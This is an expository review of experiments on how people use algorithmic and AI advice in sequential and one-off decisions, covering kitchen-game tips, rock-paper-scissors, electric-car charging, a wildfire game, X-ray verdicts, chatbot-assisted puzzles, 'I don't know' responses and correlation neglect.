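Researchers describe such a game as a Markov decision process. It consists of the situations a player can be in, the moves available in each, the reward for each move, and the probability of each situation that could follow. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current situation and move, not on earlier ones.

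If the game is small enough, a computer can find the best strategy by working backwards from the end. The value of a move is its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to, assuming the best play from then on:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')], \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the present situation, $a$ the move and $s'$ the next situation. If each minute counts as −1, charging 40% at the first station has a value of −62 and charging 20% a value of −76, so charging 20% loses 14 minutes. Added up over a game, these losses give the player's average shortfall from the best strategy $\pi^*$:

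$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)\right]$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward of the player's own strategy. The player sees only her total, but the experimenter can trace it to the moves that caused it. The experimenter can also tell whether advice was right when the player received it, even if bad luck spoiled the result.

### Tips for a kitchen

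Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, used these values to write advice. (*Management Science* published the work in 2026 as *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*.) In their game, the player manages a chef, a sous-chef and a server to make four burgers in as few steps as possible. Each burger needs chopping, cooking and plating, in that order. The chef takes 1 step to chop, 4 to cook and 6 to plate. The sous-chef takes 2, 8 and 2 steps for the same tasks, and the server takes 3, 12 and 1. Players learn these speeds only by assigning tasks, and they often have to choose between giving an idle worker an unsuitable task and keeping that worker waiting for a better one.

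In the normal version, people played three rounds with all three workers, and the best possible time was 20 steps. In the disrupted version, the chef left after two rounds. Players then played four rounds with the other two workers, and the best possible time was 34 steps.

To find its tips, the team first had 183 people play the normal version and 172 the disrupted version without any advice. A neural network that had learned to play well supplied estimates of $Q^*$. The algorithm then went through simple candidate rules, such as "Chef should never plate". For each rule $\rho$, it took the recorded games, replaced the player's move with the rule's move wherever the rule applied, and added up the values:

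$$\text{score}(\rho) = \text{mean over games of } \sum_{t} Q^*(s_t, m_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $m_t$ is the move after any replacement. The algorithm used only the games of the weakest quarter of players, discarded rules that seldom applied or that often contradicted the network's own play, and chose the remaining rule with the highest score as the tip. The calculation assumes that a tip changes a player's moves without much changing the situations she meets. That is an odd assumption for a game in which each choice changes the next, though Bastani and colleagues report that the situations did not shift much in practice.

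The team then recruited new players, 1,317 for the normal version and 1,011 for the disrupted one, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The first group got no tip, the second got the algorithm's tip, and the third got the tip that earlier players had voted for most often. The fourth got a tip from a cruder algorithm, which copied the most common moves of the best strategy whether or not they mattered much. The table shows the average number of steps in the final round.

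| Source of the tip | Normal kitchen | Steps | Disrupted kitchen | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tip | – | 23.9 | – | 37.8 |
| Algorithm | Chef should never plate | 23.0 | Server should cook twice | 37.1 |
| Earlier players' vote | Strategically leave some workers idle | 24.1 | Server should cook once | 37.6 |
| Cruder algorithm | Chef should chop once | 24.0 | Sous-chef should plate twice | 38.4 |

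The algorithm's tip was significantly better than every alternative in both versions. On average, it closed only about a fifth of the gap between unadvised play and the best possible time, though Bastani and colleagues call the improvement substantial. (For the normal kitchen, their text reports a time of 22.5 steps and their appendix 23.0, so the gain is larger in the text.) The effect was more striking among the best players. In the disrupted kitchen, 19% of players given the algorithm's tip finished in 34 steps, compared with under 1% in each of the other groups.

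Players who got the cruder algorithm's tip for the disrupted kitchen were slower than players who got no tip, even though the tip is part of the best strategy. Bastani and colleagues point out that plating comes last, when it is too late to save much time, and that cooking is the bottleneck.

The advice "Server should cook twice" leaves the sous-chef more time to chop and plate. The server takes 12 steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef takes 8. If the sous-chef cooks three burgers, she is busy for 24 steps. If each of them cooks two, the server is busy for 24 steps and the sous-chef for only 16. The advice looks bad because the server cooks more slowly, and players had also just spent two rounds learning not to let the server cook.

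In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri counted players as complying if their game matched the tip, whatever their reason. By this measure, 83 to 88% complied with "Server should cook once" and 24 to 48% with "Server should cook twice". These agreement rates are badly misleading. Players without a tip had the server cook once about as often, so that tip hardly influenced anyone. Fewer players complied with the algorithm's tip, to cook twice, but it persuaded some of them to do something that players seldom did on their own. Compliance with it also roughly doubled over the four rounds. Players didn't know whether a tip came from a person or a machine, so a dislike of algorithms can't explain their reluctance.

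Players who had the algorithm's tip were also more likely to have the server chop only once, which is part of the best strategy, though no tip mentioned it. Bastani and colleagues take this as evidence that players combined the tip with their own experience. Some of the effect may come from the tip itself, since a server who spends 24 steps cooking has little time left to chop. The tip stayed on the screen until the last round, so the experiment can't show what players would have done without it.

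### Why good tips went unused

Lee and Sinchaisri looked for reasons in the comments of the 247 players who had received the tip "Server should cook twice". Some treated it as a rule and adjusted the rest of their game to it. Others took it as a hint to use the server more, or as something to try once. Many ignored it at first, usually because they had seen how slowly the server cooked.

Two players show how much depended on the first attempt at following the tip. One ignored it for two rounds and took 38 steps each time, then followed it for two rounds and took 34 steps each time. The other followed it in the first round and took 41 steps, then ignored it and took 38 steps in each remaining round.

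The second player drew a reasonable conclusion from the evidence. The tip helps only if the rest of the strategy fits it, and one failed attempt can't show whether the tip or the strategy caused the failure. Lee and Sinchaisri also note that players can finish in 35 steps with the server cooking once, so the tip saves only one step over a well-played alternative. For someone with four rounds to play and a bonus for each, the strategy that is easier to find may well have been the better choice.

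In a follow-up, Lee and Sinchaisri had 60 new people play with the same tip and asked them before each round whether they meant to follow it. Players' intentions did not correlate significantly with what they did in the first two disrupted rounds, and the correlations in the last two were only 0.29 and 0.32. Some people therefore wanted to follow the tip but failed, and a researcher looking only at their moves would conclude that they had rejected it.

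From the second disrupted round onwards, players were less inclined to follow the tip if they found it counterintuitive or hard to carry out, or linked it to bad results. But about half of those who initially thought the tip was flawed agreed that it had given them new ideas. Advice can therefore influence people who reject it, as in Pandya and colleagues' slot-machine game.

### An opponent who reacts

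Kitchen players had to judge a tip by their time for a whole round. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024) had 176 people, mostly students, play rock-paper-scissors for money, where they could judge the advice after every move. The three options never change, but an opponent remembers earlier rounds and reacts to them, so each choice can affect what the opponent does next.

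No computer can calculate the best strategy against a person in advance, and someone who plays at random only breaks even on average. The advising algorithm instead searched the opponent's earlier moves for patterns, such as repeating a winning choice and changing a losing one.

In the main part of the experiment, 88 players received the algorithm's advice while playing 50 rounds against people who had none. They made a first choice before seeing the advice, and after each round they saw whether that choice and the advice would each have won. Always following the advice would have raised the chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2% and cut the chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%. With 2 points for a win and 1 for a draw, this would have added about 4.5 points over 50 rounds. Luck alone typically moves the total by nearly 6 points, so it was hard for any player to see that the advice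 was good.

Players rejected 50.2% of the recommendations that contradicted their first choice and scored 50.13 points on average, where 50 is a tie. The half of players who rejected advice least often did better than their opponents, and the other half did worse. The table shows how often players rejected the next recommendation, depending on what had just happened.

| In the round before, the player | and won | and drew | and lost |
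|---|---|---|---|
| followed the advice | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| rejected the advice | 55% | 56% | 39% |

Some of the difference between the rows arises because certain people reject advice whatever happens, but Gill and colleagues found the same pattern when they adjusted for differences between players. Players judged the algorithm more strictly than themselves. When they had followed its advice, they treated a draw as neutral. When they had rejected it, they were as likely to do so again after a draw as after a win. Losing after rejecting contrary advice changed their behaviour mainly when the advice would have won.

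In the same experiment, the more often the algorithm gave winning advice in the first five rounds, the less often players rejected its advice later (a correlation of −0.29). Losing advice was significantly related to later rejections only when Gill and colleagues counted it over at least the first 15 rounds. These results don't support the idea that an early error does lasting damage while an early success matters little.

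All 176 people also played 50 rounds against a copy of the algorithm that advised them. They rejected 43.9% of all recommendations in these rounds, compared with 35.2% against a human opponent. Gill and colleagues suggest that players saw little point in advice that could only make them equal to their opponent.

### Exact instructions or general principles

The advice in the rock-paper-scissors study named an exact move, while players in the kitchen game got a principle and had to work out the moves themselves. In *Algorithmic Advice*, Sinchaisri (2026) compared the two kinds of advice in a game about driving an electric car. The results come from a conference talk and are preliminary.

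Players drove past a row of charging stations, with uncertain traffic between them. Each stop took 30 minutes plus charging time, and charging slowed as the battery filled. Running out of charge added 300 minutes. A computer can solve this game exactly, so Sinchaisri could score each player from 0, for the worst possible decisions, to 1, for the best.

In the first experiment, 102 people played seven rounds. They played a short map and a long map without help, then the short map three times with advice, then both maps again without help. The advice gave some people an exact amount to charge at each stop and others a general rule, such as charging just enough for the next two stretches of road.

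People given exact advice did better while they had it, but people given the general rule did better once the advice stopped, most clearly in the more complex of two traffic conditions and on the long map. At that point, 76% of the general group kept to the best strategy, compared with 55% of the exact group. Sinchaisri reports no significance test for the difference between these percentages and describes the performance gap on the long map as consistent but not yet conclusive.

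The second experiment, with 400 people, tested how far the learning carried over. After two rounds with advice, some people played the same map twice and then a version with different traffic, which changed the best places to charge. Others played three rounds on a long map they had never seen. The general rule helped more than the other advice only on the map with different traffic. On the unchanged map, remembering the right amounts was enough, and on the new map neither kind of advice helped more than the other.

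Some participants also got a reason with their advice, for instance that fewer stops save time because each one takes 30 minutes. With a reason, people learned about as much from exact advice as from the general rule. They were also more likely to follow either kind of advice when it came with a reason.

Sinchaisri concludes that people learn from the work of turning a principle into an action, not from the information in the advice. But people who were told exactly how much to charge, and why, seem to have learned as much, although they had nothing to work out. A more specific version of the general rule, which left players less to work out, taught them less than the plain version, which supports Sinchaisri's conclusion. However, the experiment had twelve combinations of advice, reasons and maps, with about 33 people in each, so finding no difference between two of them is weak evidence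 that they are equal.

### What remains when the advice stops

Sinchaisri could compare what people had learned only because the game continued after the advice ended. Results from such a phase are easy to misread without a comparison group that never had advice. Suppose people score 60 before they get advice, 80 with it and 65 after it ends. The fall from 80 to 65 shows that most of the gain depended on having the advice. The rise from 60 to 65 suggests learning, but if another group practised without advice for the same time and went from 60 to 68, the advised group learned less than it would have alone.

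Scores fell when Szőcs and colleagues withdrew their advice. The drop by itself does not show that the advice had harmed anyone or that people had lost any skill, because anyone who loses a useful source of information will do worse.

Neither charging experiment had a group that never received advice, so they can show that general advice taught more than exact advice, but not that exact advice left people worse off than no advice. Sinchaisri's warning that systems built for immediate performance "can actively degrade long-run capability" goes beyond this evidence. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) included a group without advice. Everyone worked on four events and did the first and last alone. For the second and third, 146 people had advice from generative AI and 154 did not.

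The amount of advice may matter as well as the kind. In a pilot with 60 students, which Sinchaisri presented in the same talk, players learned where to park a food truck. Those who had advice in 10% of rounds followed it 98.5% of the time, compared with 84.7% for those who had it in 90% of rounds. The group with less advice also earned more once the advice stopped (14.1 against 11.1), though that difference may only reflect their extra practice at deciding alone. The phases of these games last minutes, so they are weak evidence about the loss of skill in workplaces, which takes months or years.

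### Changing the kind of help

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, built a system that learns which kind of help to give. Participants read the goals and medical conditions of a series of fictional people and chose the better of two exercise plans for each. A participant's choice does not alter the next case, but the help she receives can change what she knows when she reaches it. The Markov decision process therefore describes the system's decisions. The system can give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that shows both on request.

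The system takes into account what the case is about, how well the person has done so far, whether she enjoys thinking hard (which psychologists call "need for cognition"), and whether the AI's recommendation is right. Its reward for each case combines two aims:

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\,d$$

$p$ is 1 if the person gets the present case right, and $d$ is 1 if she later gets a related case right without help. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 trains the system for accuracy, and setting it to 1 trains it for learning. The system learned from the records of 142 people who had received the four kinds of help in a mostly random order. Because the records were complete, the training could credit each piece of help with a test result that came much later.

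In the first experiment, 316 people answered 6 questions alone, 21 with help and 6 more alone. In the second, 964 people answered 9 alone, 15 with help and 9 more alone. The AI was right a little over 70% of the time. In both experiments, people using the accuracy-trained system made better decisions than people who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. Some groups also did better than the AI alone. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition were right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people unaided.

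The comparison favors the system, because the experimenters had given it information about when the AI was wrong, and it had learned to withhold help in many of those cases. An announcement by Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, describes the system as taking account of the AI's confidence, but an AI's real confidence is a much less reliable signal of error than the information the system received. Even though that information was perfect, people fell well short of the accuracy that was possible. Someone who followed every correct recommendation and answered the other cases at the unaided rate of 59% would have been right about 88% of the time.

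Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition did better on the final unaided questions after using the learning-trained system than after using the accuracy-trained one, but this difference did not reappear in the second, larger experiment. The learning-trained system did not teach people significantly more than constant recommendations did in either experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the second experiment gave help on too few questions for people to learn much. Neither experiment had a group that never received help, so it is unclear whether any of the systems taught people more than practice alone would have.

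In the second experiment, among people with a low need for cognition, those who saw only explanations learned more than those who also saw recommendations, but they were also misled more often when the AI was wrong. In this task, the explanation for a wrong recommendation was factually correct but irrelevant, so someone could learn a true fact about running and still choose the wrong plan. This result complicates the idea that overreliance is a sign of not thinking.

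### Taking moves away

Kitchen players ignored a good tip at first, and rock-paper-scissors players rejected half of the advice that contradicted them. The wildfire game in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* avoids the problem of ignored advice by removing some of the player's possible moves. The game is played on a map of 100 forest tiles. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, while the other fires may spread. The score is the number of tiles still healthy when the last fire goes out.

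An AI that has learned the game rates every burning tile, and the system rescales the ratings so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The player can choose only from the tiles in the set

$$C = \{a : \tilde{q}(a) \ge \tilde{q}(a_{\text{best}}) - \varepsilon\}$$

where $\tilde{q}(a)$ is the rescaled rating of tile $a$ and $\varepsilon$ sets how much freedom the player has. (The system also adds a little randomness to the ratings.) If four tiles are burning, with ratings of 1, 0.95, 0.8 and 0, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 leaves the player two tiles and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 leaves three. At 0 she can only do what the AI would do, and at 1 she can choose any tile.

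Each of the 1,600 participants played ten games with varying values of $\varepsilon$. The best values were around 0.1, and at the best setting players earned an average reward 29.65% higher than people playing freely and 2.31% higher than the AI playing alone. The reward counts tiles that catch fire as losses, so players lost roughly 30% fewer tiles than they would have without the system.

The system can beat both the person and the AI because their weaknesses differ. The AI is a much better player, so removing the tiles it rates poorly prevents people's worst mistakes. When the AI gives several tiles nearly the same rating, a person looking at the map may choose better among them. The researchers do not yet know what determines the size of this benefit. The 2.31% figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the best setting from the same games that they then compared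 with the AI.

People don't need to know when to trust the AI, a judgement that many participants in other experiments get wrong. But they can't overrule the AI when it leaves out the right move, which would matter far more in a real fire than in a game.

The game can measure how restricting players to the AI's set affects their scores, but not how much they would rely on the AI if they were free to refuse. Every move falls within the set, so the rate of agreement is 100% even for a player who would have ignored all of the AI's suggestions. To measure voluntary reliance, experimenters would need another group who see the same tiles highlighted but can choose any tile.

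## Series of separate judgements with AI advice

In the most common design, people judge a series of unrelated cases, an adviser recommends an answer to each one, and the experimenter decides beforehand how often the adviser will be wrong. In a typical example, *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), 46 people viewed X-rays of arms, legs, hands and feet. Each image had a verdict above it, "Fractured" or "Not fractured", and people pressed a key to agree or disagree. Each person judged the same 196 images with verdicts supposedly from an AI and with verdicts supposedly from other participants. The verdicts were right about 65% of the time.

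People agreed with 82% of the correct verdicts and 26% of the wrong ones, whoever the adviser was. Unless the images with wrong verdicts were unusually hard or easy, the advice raised agreement by only about four percentage points in each case. Someone who ignored the verdicts and judged 78% of the X-rays correctly would have agreed with 78% of the correct verdicts and 22% of the wrong ones, since on a yes/no question they would agree with wrong advice exactly when they were wrong themselves. Those two rates add up to 100 for anyone who ignores the advice, while the participants' rates add up to 108.

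The one effect of the AI label was that people took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to verdicts from the AI. The delay persisted in a second experiment, where the human advisers were supposedly expert radiologists. van Maanen and colleagues explain it with a model in which a person gathers evidence until it passes a threshold, and they estimate a slightly higher threshold for AI advice. On this account, people were more cautious with the AI but agreed with it just as often.

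Unlike a bandit task, this design gives every case a known right answer, so researchers can score each decision separately. The cases can be X-rays, exam questions or court records instead of coloured boxes, and the adviser can be a chatbot that explains its advice. Because the cases are unconnected, experimenters can make the advice right on one case and wrong on the next, and compare the same person's responses to both.

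This design gives people less to learn from, because many of the experiments never reveal the right answers and judging one X-ray teaches a person little about the next. It also excludes questions without a known right answer, which, as Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, are a growing part of expert work.

### How experimenters make an adviser wrong

Experimenters can produce a given error rate in several ways, which lead to different kinds of errors. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) drew a random number on each trial to give the adviser a 70% chance of being correct. Such an adviser is wrong as often on easy cases as on hard ones. Tsuchiya and Baba trained many simple models on real data and kept only those that got exactly 35 of 50 test cases right. Those models make natural errors, which cluster on particular cases.

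Researchers can give a chatbot hidden instructions to defend a particular answer, as Shaw and Nave (2026) did in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They can also give no such instructions and choose questions that the chatbot gets wrong, as Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) did in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Jones and colleagues chose questions for each participant based on that person's earlier answers, so that the adviser could always argue for a right or a wrong answer as the experiment required. As a result, some questions came up far more often than others.

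### Relying on advice for the hard cases

In the moving-dots experiment of Kumar and colleagues, people had to find out for themselves how good the AI was, and some stopped asking it after a few trials. Liang and colleagues used similar dots but told people that the algorithm was right 70% of the time, on easy and hard images alike. They chose 70% because it lies between people's accuracy alone on the easy images (about 95%) and on the hard ones (about 52%, little better than guessing). The best policy was therefore to ignore the algorithm on easy images and follow it on hard ones.

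In the first two experiments, 55 students sorted mammograms into cancerous and normal, and 32 others judged whether dots were drifting left or right. They practised on easy images with feedback, then took a long test without feedback, in which a recommendation appeared beside some images. On easy images they were right about 90% of the time and the recommendation made little difference, so they must have overruled it when it was wrong. On hard images it raised their accuracy by 13 points to 59% for mammograms, and by 4 points to 60% for dots, but they would have reached about 70% by following it every time.

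The next experiment analysed data from 162 students, who saw a recommendation only if they pressed a key and waited a second. One group had practised only on easy trials. The other had also practised on 80 hard trials, scored 53% on them, and seen that score. In the test, both groups asked for help on about 8% of the easy trials. On the hard trials, the group that had practised only on easy ones asked 30% of the time, and the other group 40%. The extra practice had not made students better at seeing the motion, but it had shown them how poorly they saw it on hard trials.

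Students were right on about 78% of trials overall. They would have been right on about 74% if they had never asked for the algorithm's advice, 70% if they had always followed it, and about 82% if they had followed it on every hard trial and no easy one. They tended to use the advice on the right trials, and got about half of the available gain. They missed the rest by not asking. When they did ask on a hard trial, they were right 67% of the time, so they must usually have taken the algorithm's answer.

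After each block, some students also saw how accurate they had been on easy and hard dot images. Seeing these scores had no overall effect on how often students asked for the algorithm's advice, but it reduced requests from 24% of trials to 15% among those who had practised only on easy images. Liang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the scores drew these students' attention to their own progress instead of the algorithm's advantage. A third experiment added hints about strategy. From the whole series, Liang and colleagues conclude that more chances to learn about the algorithm led people to use it more and to check its recommendations more.

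Liang and colleagues contrast their results with a 1986 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, in which people judged from report cards whether students had won honours. Participants had a simple rule that was right 70% of the time, and one group read that people who tried to beat it usually did a lot worse. Most departed from the rule anyway and scored lower than if they had followed it. Feedback made them depart from it more. The best policy in that experiment was to follow the rule on every card, whereas the students in Liang's study had good reason to use their own judgement on easy images, where they were better than the algorithm.

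### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

Liang's students knew the adviser's error rate and could see which images were hard. Shaw and Nave's participants had neither aid. They answered questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The first answer that comes to mind is ten cents for the ball, but the right answer is five.

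In the first of three experiments, 359 people answered seven such questions in a laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone. The other 238 had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) beside each question and could use it or not. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on a random half of the questions and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, each time with a short, confident explanation.

People opened the AI chat on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they gave the AI's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

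The 79.8% figure greatly overstates the chatbot's influence, though that influence was still large. The figure leaves out questions on which people never opened the chat, and it includes people who would have chosen the tempting answer without help. Accuracy is a better measure. People working alone were right 45.8% of the time, while people with access to the chatbot were right 71.0% of the time when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Correct advice therefore corrected a net 46% of the answers that would have been wrong, and faulty advice made wrong a net 31% of those that would have been right.

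The figures also can't show how closely people checked the answers. People rejected the chatbot's answer on 20% of the trials where it was faulty and only 7% of those where it was correct, so at least some of them were checking. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test rejected faulty answers more often, and people with more trust in AI accepted them more often.

More worryingly, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people without it, although the chatbot was wrong half the time. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they saw more faulty answers. They got no feedback, so they had no way of telling how many answers were faulty.

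The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per question. The time limit made them less accurate, but they opened the chat about as often as people with unlimited time (50% and 54% of questions) and followed faulty answers about as often (72% and 75%). Shaw and Nave had expected the time limit to push people towards the chatbot.

### When "I don't know" is an option

Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments had to answer every question, but outside the laboratory people can often decline. Marcoccia and colleagues studied how advice affects that choice. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's kit or the pet a character keeps. Participants could leave any question blank or say that they didn't know. The team chose details that seldom appear in writing,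 because language models learn mostly from text and tend to invent such details. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got these questions wrong almost every time.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the model declined 6%. About a tenth of requests to the model had failed, so the team repeated the experiment with recorded answers, and the gap widened to 44% without AI and 3% with it. In a later experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside every question, and the rates were similar, at 35% and 1%.

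The extra answers were mostly wrong, as one would expect with such an adviser. But people with AI advice also gave fewer correct answers. Without payment for accuracy, they answered only 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people working alone. If the advice had only led people to answer questions they would otherwise have left blank, the number of correct answers would not have fallen. Some people must have accepted the model's answer when they already had the right one or would have found it. Average confidence still rose from 30 to 76 on a scale of 0 to 100.

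Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was wrong, the disappearance of "I don't know" can't be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The advice was indeed unreliable on these questions, but the participants didn't know that the questions were traps. Someone whose chatbot usually answers factual questions correctly has decent grounds for expecting it to get the colour of a kit right. Following its advice is then reasonable, even though the experimenters had arranged for it to be wrong. The value of a habit of checking depends on how often such traps come up, which these experiments don't measure.

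### Paying people to be right

If people follow wrong advice because they aren't trying, paying them for correct answers should help. Both teams tested this and got different results.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 450 people answered the puzzles online. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned after every question whether they had been right. When they asked for advice and it was faulty, they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people with neither payment nor feedback. This difference could reflect greater vigilance, but payment and feedback may also have affected people's own thinking. Each person answered one question without the chatbot, which shows that effect.

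| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Net share of would-be wrong answers that correct advice repaired | 45% | 47% |
| Net share of would-be right answers that faulty advice spoiled | 28% | 29% |

The last two rows, which apply the control-group calculation to the accuracy figures, barely differ between the columns. Paid people solved more puzzles by themselves, so they more often disagreed with the tempting wrong answer and rejected it. With the faulty chatbot, they still lost about the same fraction of the answers they would have got right. The unaided figure comes from a single question per person, so the true figures may match less closely, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the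 feedback. But the results give little reason to think that people became better at spotting the chatbot's mistakes as such.

Marcoccia and colleagues paid people 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one, and paid nothing for "I don't know". They had predicted that the stakes would make people decline to answer more often and that AI advice would weaken this effect, but the advice did not weaken it. In the two experiments that reminded people of the stakes before every question, people with AI advice declined about six percentage points more often when money was at stake, and people without it declined four to nine points more often. With money at stake, people with AI advice still declined only 7 or 8% of questions, while people without it declined about 40%.

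Paid people were misled less by the AI's wrong answers. Across the three experiments with stakes, unpaid people gave 61% to 74% fewer right answers than they would have without the AI's advice, while paid people gave 41% to 48% fewer. In the two experiments where the AI was optional, paid people also asked for its advice less often (in one, on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid people).

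The difference between the two sets of experiments may come from the questions. People can do better on a logic puzzle by trying harder, so payment improved their own answers. Trying harder doesn't help someone name the colour of a turtle from a film they have never seen, and in the two experiments with reminders, payment did not improve the answers of people working alone. People with AI advice could therefore earn more only by doubting the AI, and some did.

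The incentive was still far too weak to make participants doubt the AI's advice enough. In the first of the two experiments with reminders, paid participants with AI got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong. That works out to an average loss of about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for paid participants without AI.

### From an experimenter's error rate to ordinary use

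An average over a series of questions depends on the error rate that the experimenter chose. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, if the chatbot is wrong on a fraction $e$ of the questions, the expected accuracy of people with access to it is

$$71.0\,(1-e) + 31.5\,e$$

With the chatbot wrong on half the questions, as in the experiment, this comes to 51%, compared with 46% for people working alone. If the chatbot were wrong on 10% of the questions, the same behaviour would produce 67%. People would be better off without it only if it were wrong on more than about 64% of the questions. If Shaw and Nave had made the chatbot wrong every time, as Marcoccia and colleagues nearly did with theirs, the same behaviour would have produced a headline result of a 14-point drop.

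The formula assumes that people would treat the chatbot the same way at any error rate, which is doubtful. People who see fewer errors have more reason to trust it and may check its advice less. In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, people who got feedback relied more on a model with a good record. A chatbot that seldom errs could therefore mislead people less often overall, while each of its errors is more likely to mislead them.

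The results also depend on the choice of questions. Marcoccia and colleagues needed questions that their model would get wrong, and newer models do better on the same six. In July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash got most of them right, though all three were wrong about what one character drives in an Italian comedy. In ordinary use, a model makes mistakes on whatever topics it is weak on. People will catch fewer errors than in the laboratory if those are the topics they know least about, and more if they know the answers.

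Rigged questions are still the best way to study how people respond to wrong advice. If an adviser is wrong once in fifty questions, an experiment with six or seven questions per person would rarely catch anyone being misled. Raising the error rate gives researchers enough cases to compare conditions, such as paid and unpaid. To estimate how often people are misled in everyday use, researchers would also need to know how often people ask for advice, what they ask about, and how often the answers are wrong. None of these experiments measured that. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people would stop saying "I don't know" as much with an AI that is usually right. With such an AI, answering more questions would often be an improvement.

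### Several advisers, or one adviser in pieces

One proposed remedy for misplaced trust is to give people more information so they can tell when the advice is unreliable. Two 2026 experiments tested this by letting people see whether their sources agreed.

Tsuchiya and Baba had people predict incomes, reoffending and speed-dating choices with advice from one, three or five AIs, each of them right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases for its task. If advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. Three such advisers are right 93% of the time when they all agree. People were more accurate with three AIs than with one, but no more accurate with five than with three.

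People also followed wrong advice more when the panel was unanimous, while a single dissenter weakened the panel's influence. Wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at telling good advice from bad. Tsuchiya and Baba also gave some panels a more human manner. People found these panels more useful in some tasks, but on average did not conform to them more.

People in this experiment had some reason to trust a unanimous panel, because the models differed from one another. But a unanimous panel was less than 93% likely to be right, since the models had all learned from the same 500 cases and probably shared some errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. In that experiment, 240 people judged the prices of used cars over 16 trials with advice from an AI that used photographs and technical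 specifications. Some people saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw its separate assessments from the photographs alone and the specifications alone. Mishra and colleagues selected the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

They had expected the breakdown to help most when the assessments conflicted, since an overall verdict hides the conflict. But people's decisions did not change when they saw the two assessments disagree. When they saw them agree, they followed the verdict more, whether it was right or wrong. Written explanations also made people follow the advice more, which improved accuracy, but didn't help them pick out the wrong verdicts.

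The cars were a special case. With most systems, conflict between sources suggests that the answer is less reliable and agreement justifies more confidence, so the participants were applying a rule that usually works. Their failure to react to visible conflict is harder to excuse, because the same rule should have made them more careful. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what the conflict implies about the system's reliability.

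### Agreement that adds no evidence

If an AI reaches its conclusion from the same facts as a person, its agreement gives her no new information, but she may naturally treat it as an independent second opinion. Statisticians call this mistake correlation neglect.

Take an invented case. A doctor has a scan that makes a fracture 70% likely, which is odds of 7 to 3 in favour. She has also examined the patient, and what she felt points the other way with odds of 3 to 1. The examination outweighs the scan, so on balance "no fracture" is slightly more likely (56%). An AI that has seen only the scan now reports a 70% chance of a fracture. It has told her nothing, but if she counts its opinion as fresh evidence, she multiplies the odds from the scan in twice. The odds in favour of a fracture become

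$$\frac{7}{3} \times \frac{7}{3} \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 1.8$$

and she changes her mind to "fracture", now 64% sure of the less likely answer.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models such decisions by how aware each person is of the overlap between the AI's evidence and her own, and by how much she trusts the AI. In the model, a more capable AI can make a person less accurate if its evidence overlaps with hers and she counts the shared evidence twice. Trusting the AI too little can partly cancel this mistake. If the doctor gave the AI's opinion only a quarter of its proper weight, she would put the odds of a fracture at just under 1 and keep her original answer.

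The paper tests the model on ChatBench, an existing dataset in which the same people answered questions with different AIs. AI help raised accuracy by 21 points, but by the model's estimate, people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. With GPT-4o, the stronger AI, they would have done at least as well by letting it answer the questions alone. With Llama-3.1-8b, the weaker one, they were close to the point where a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

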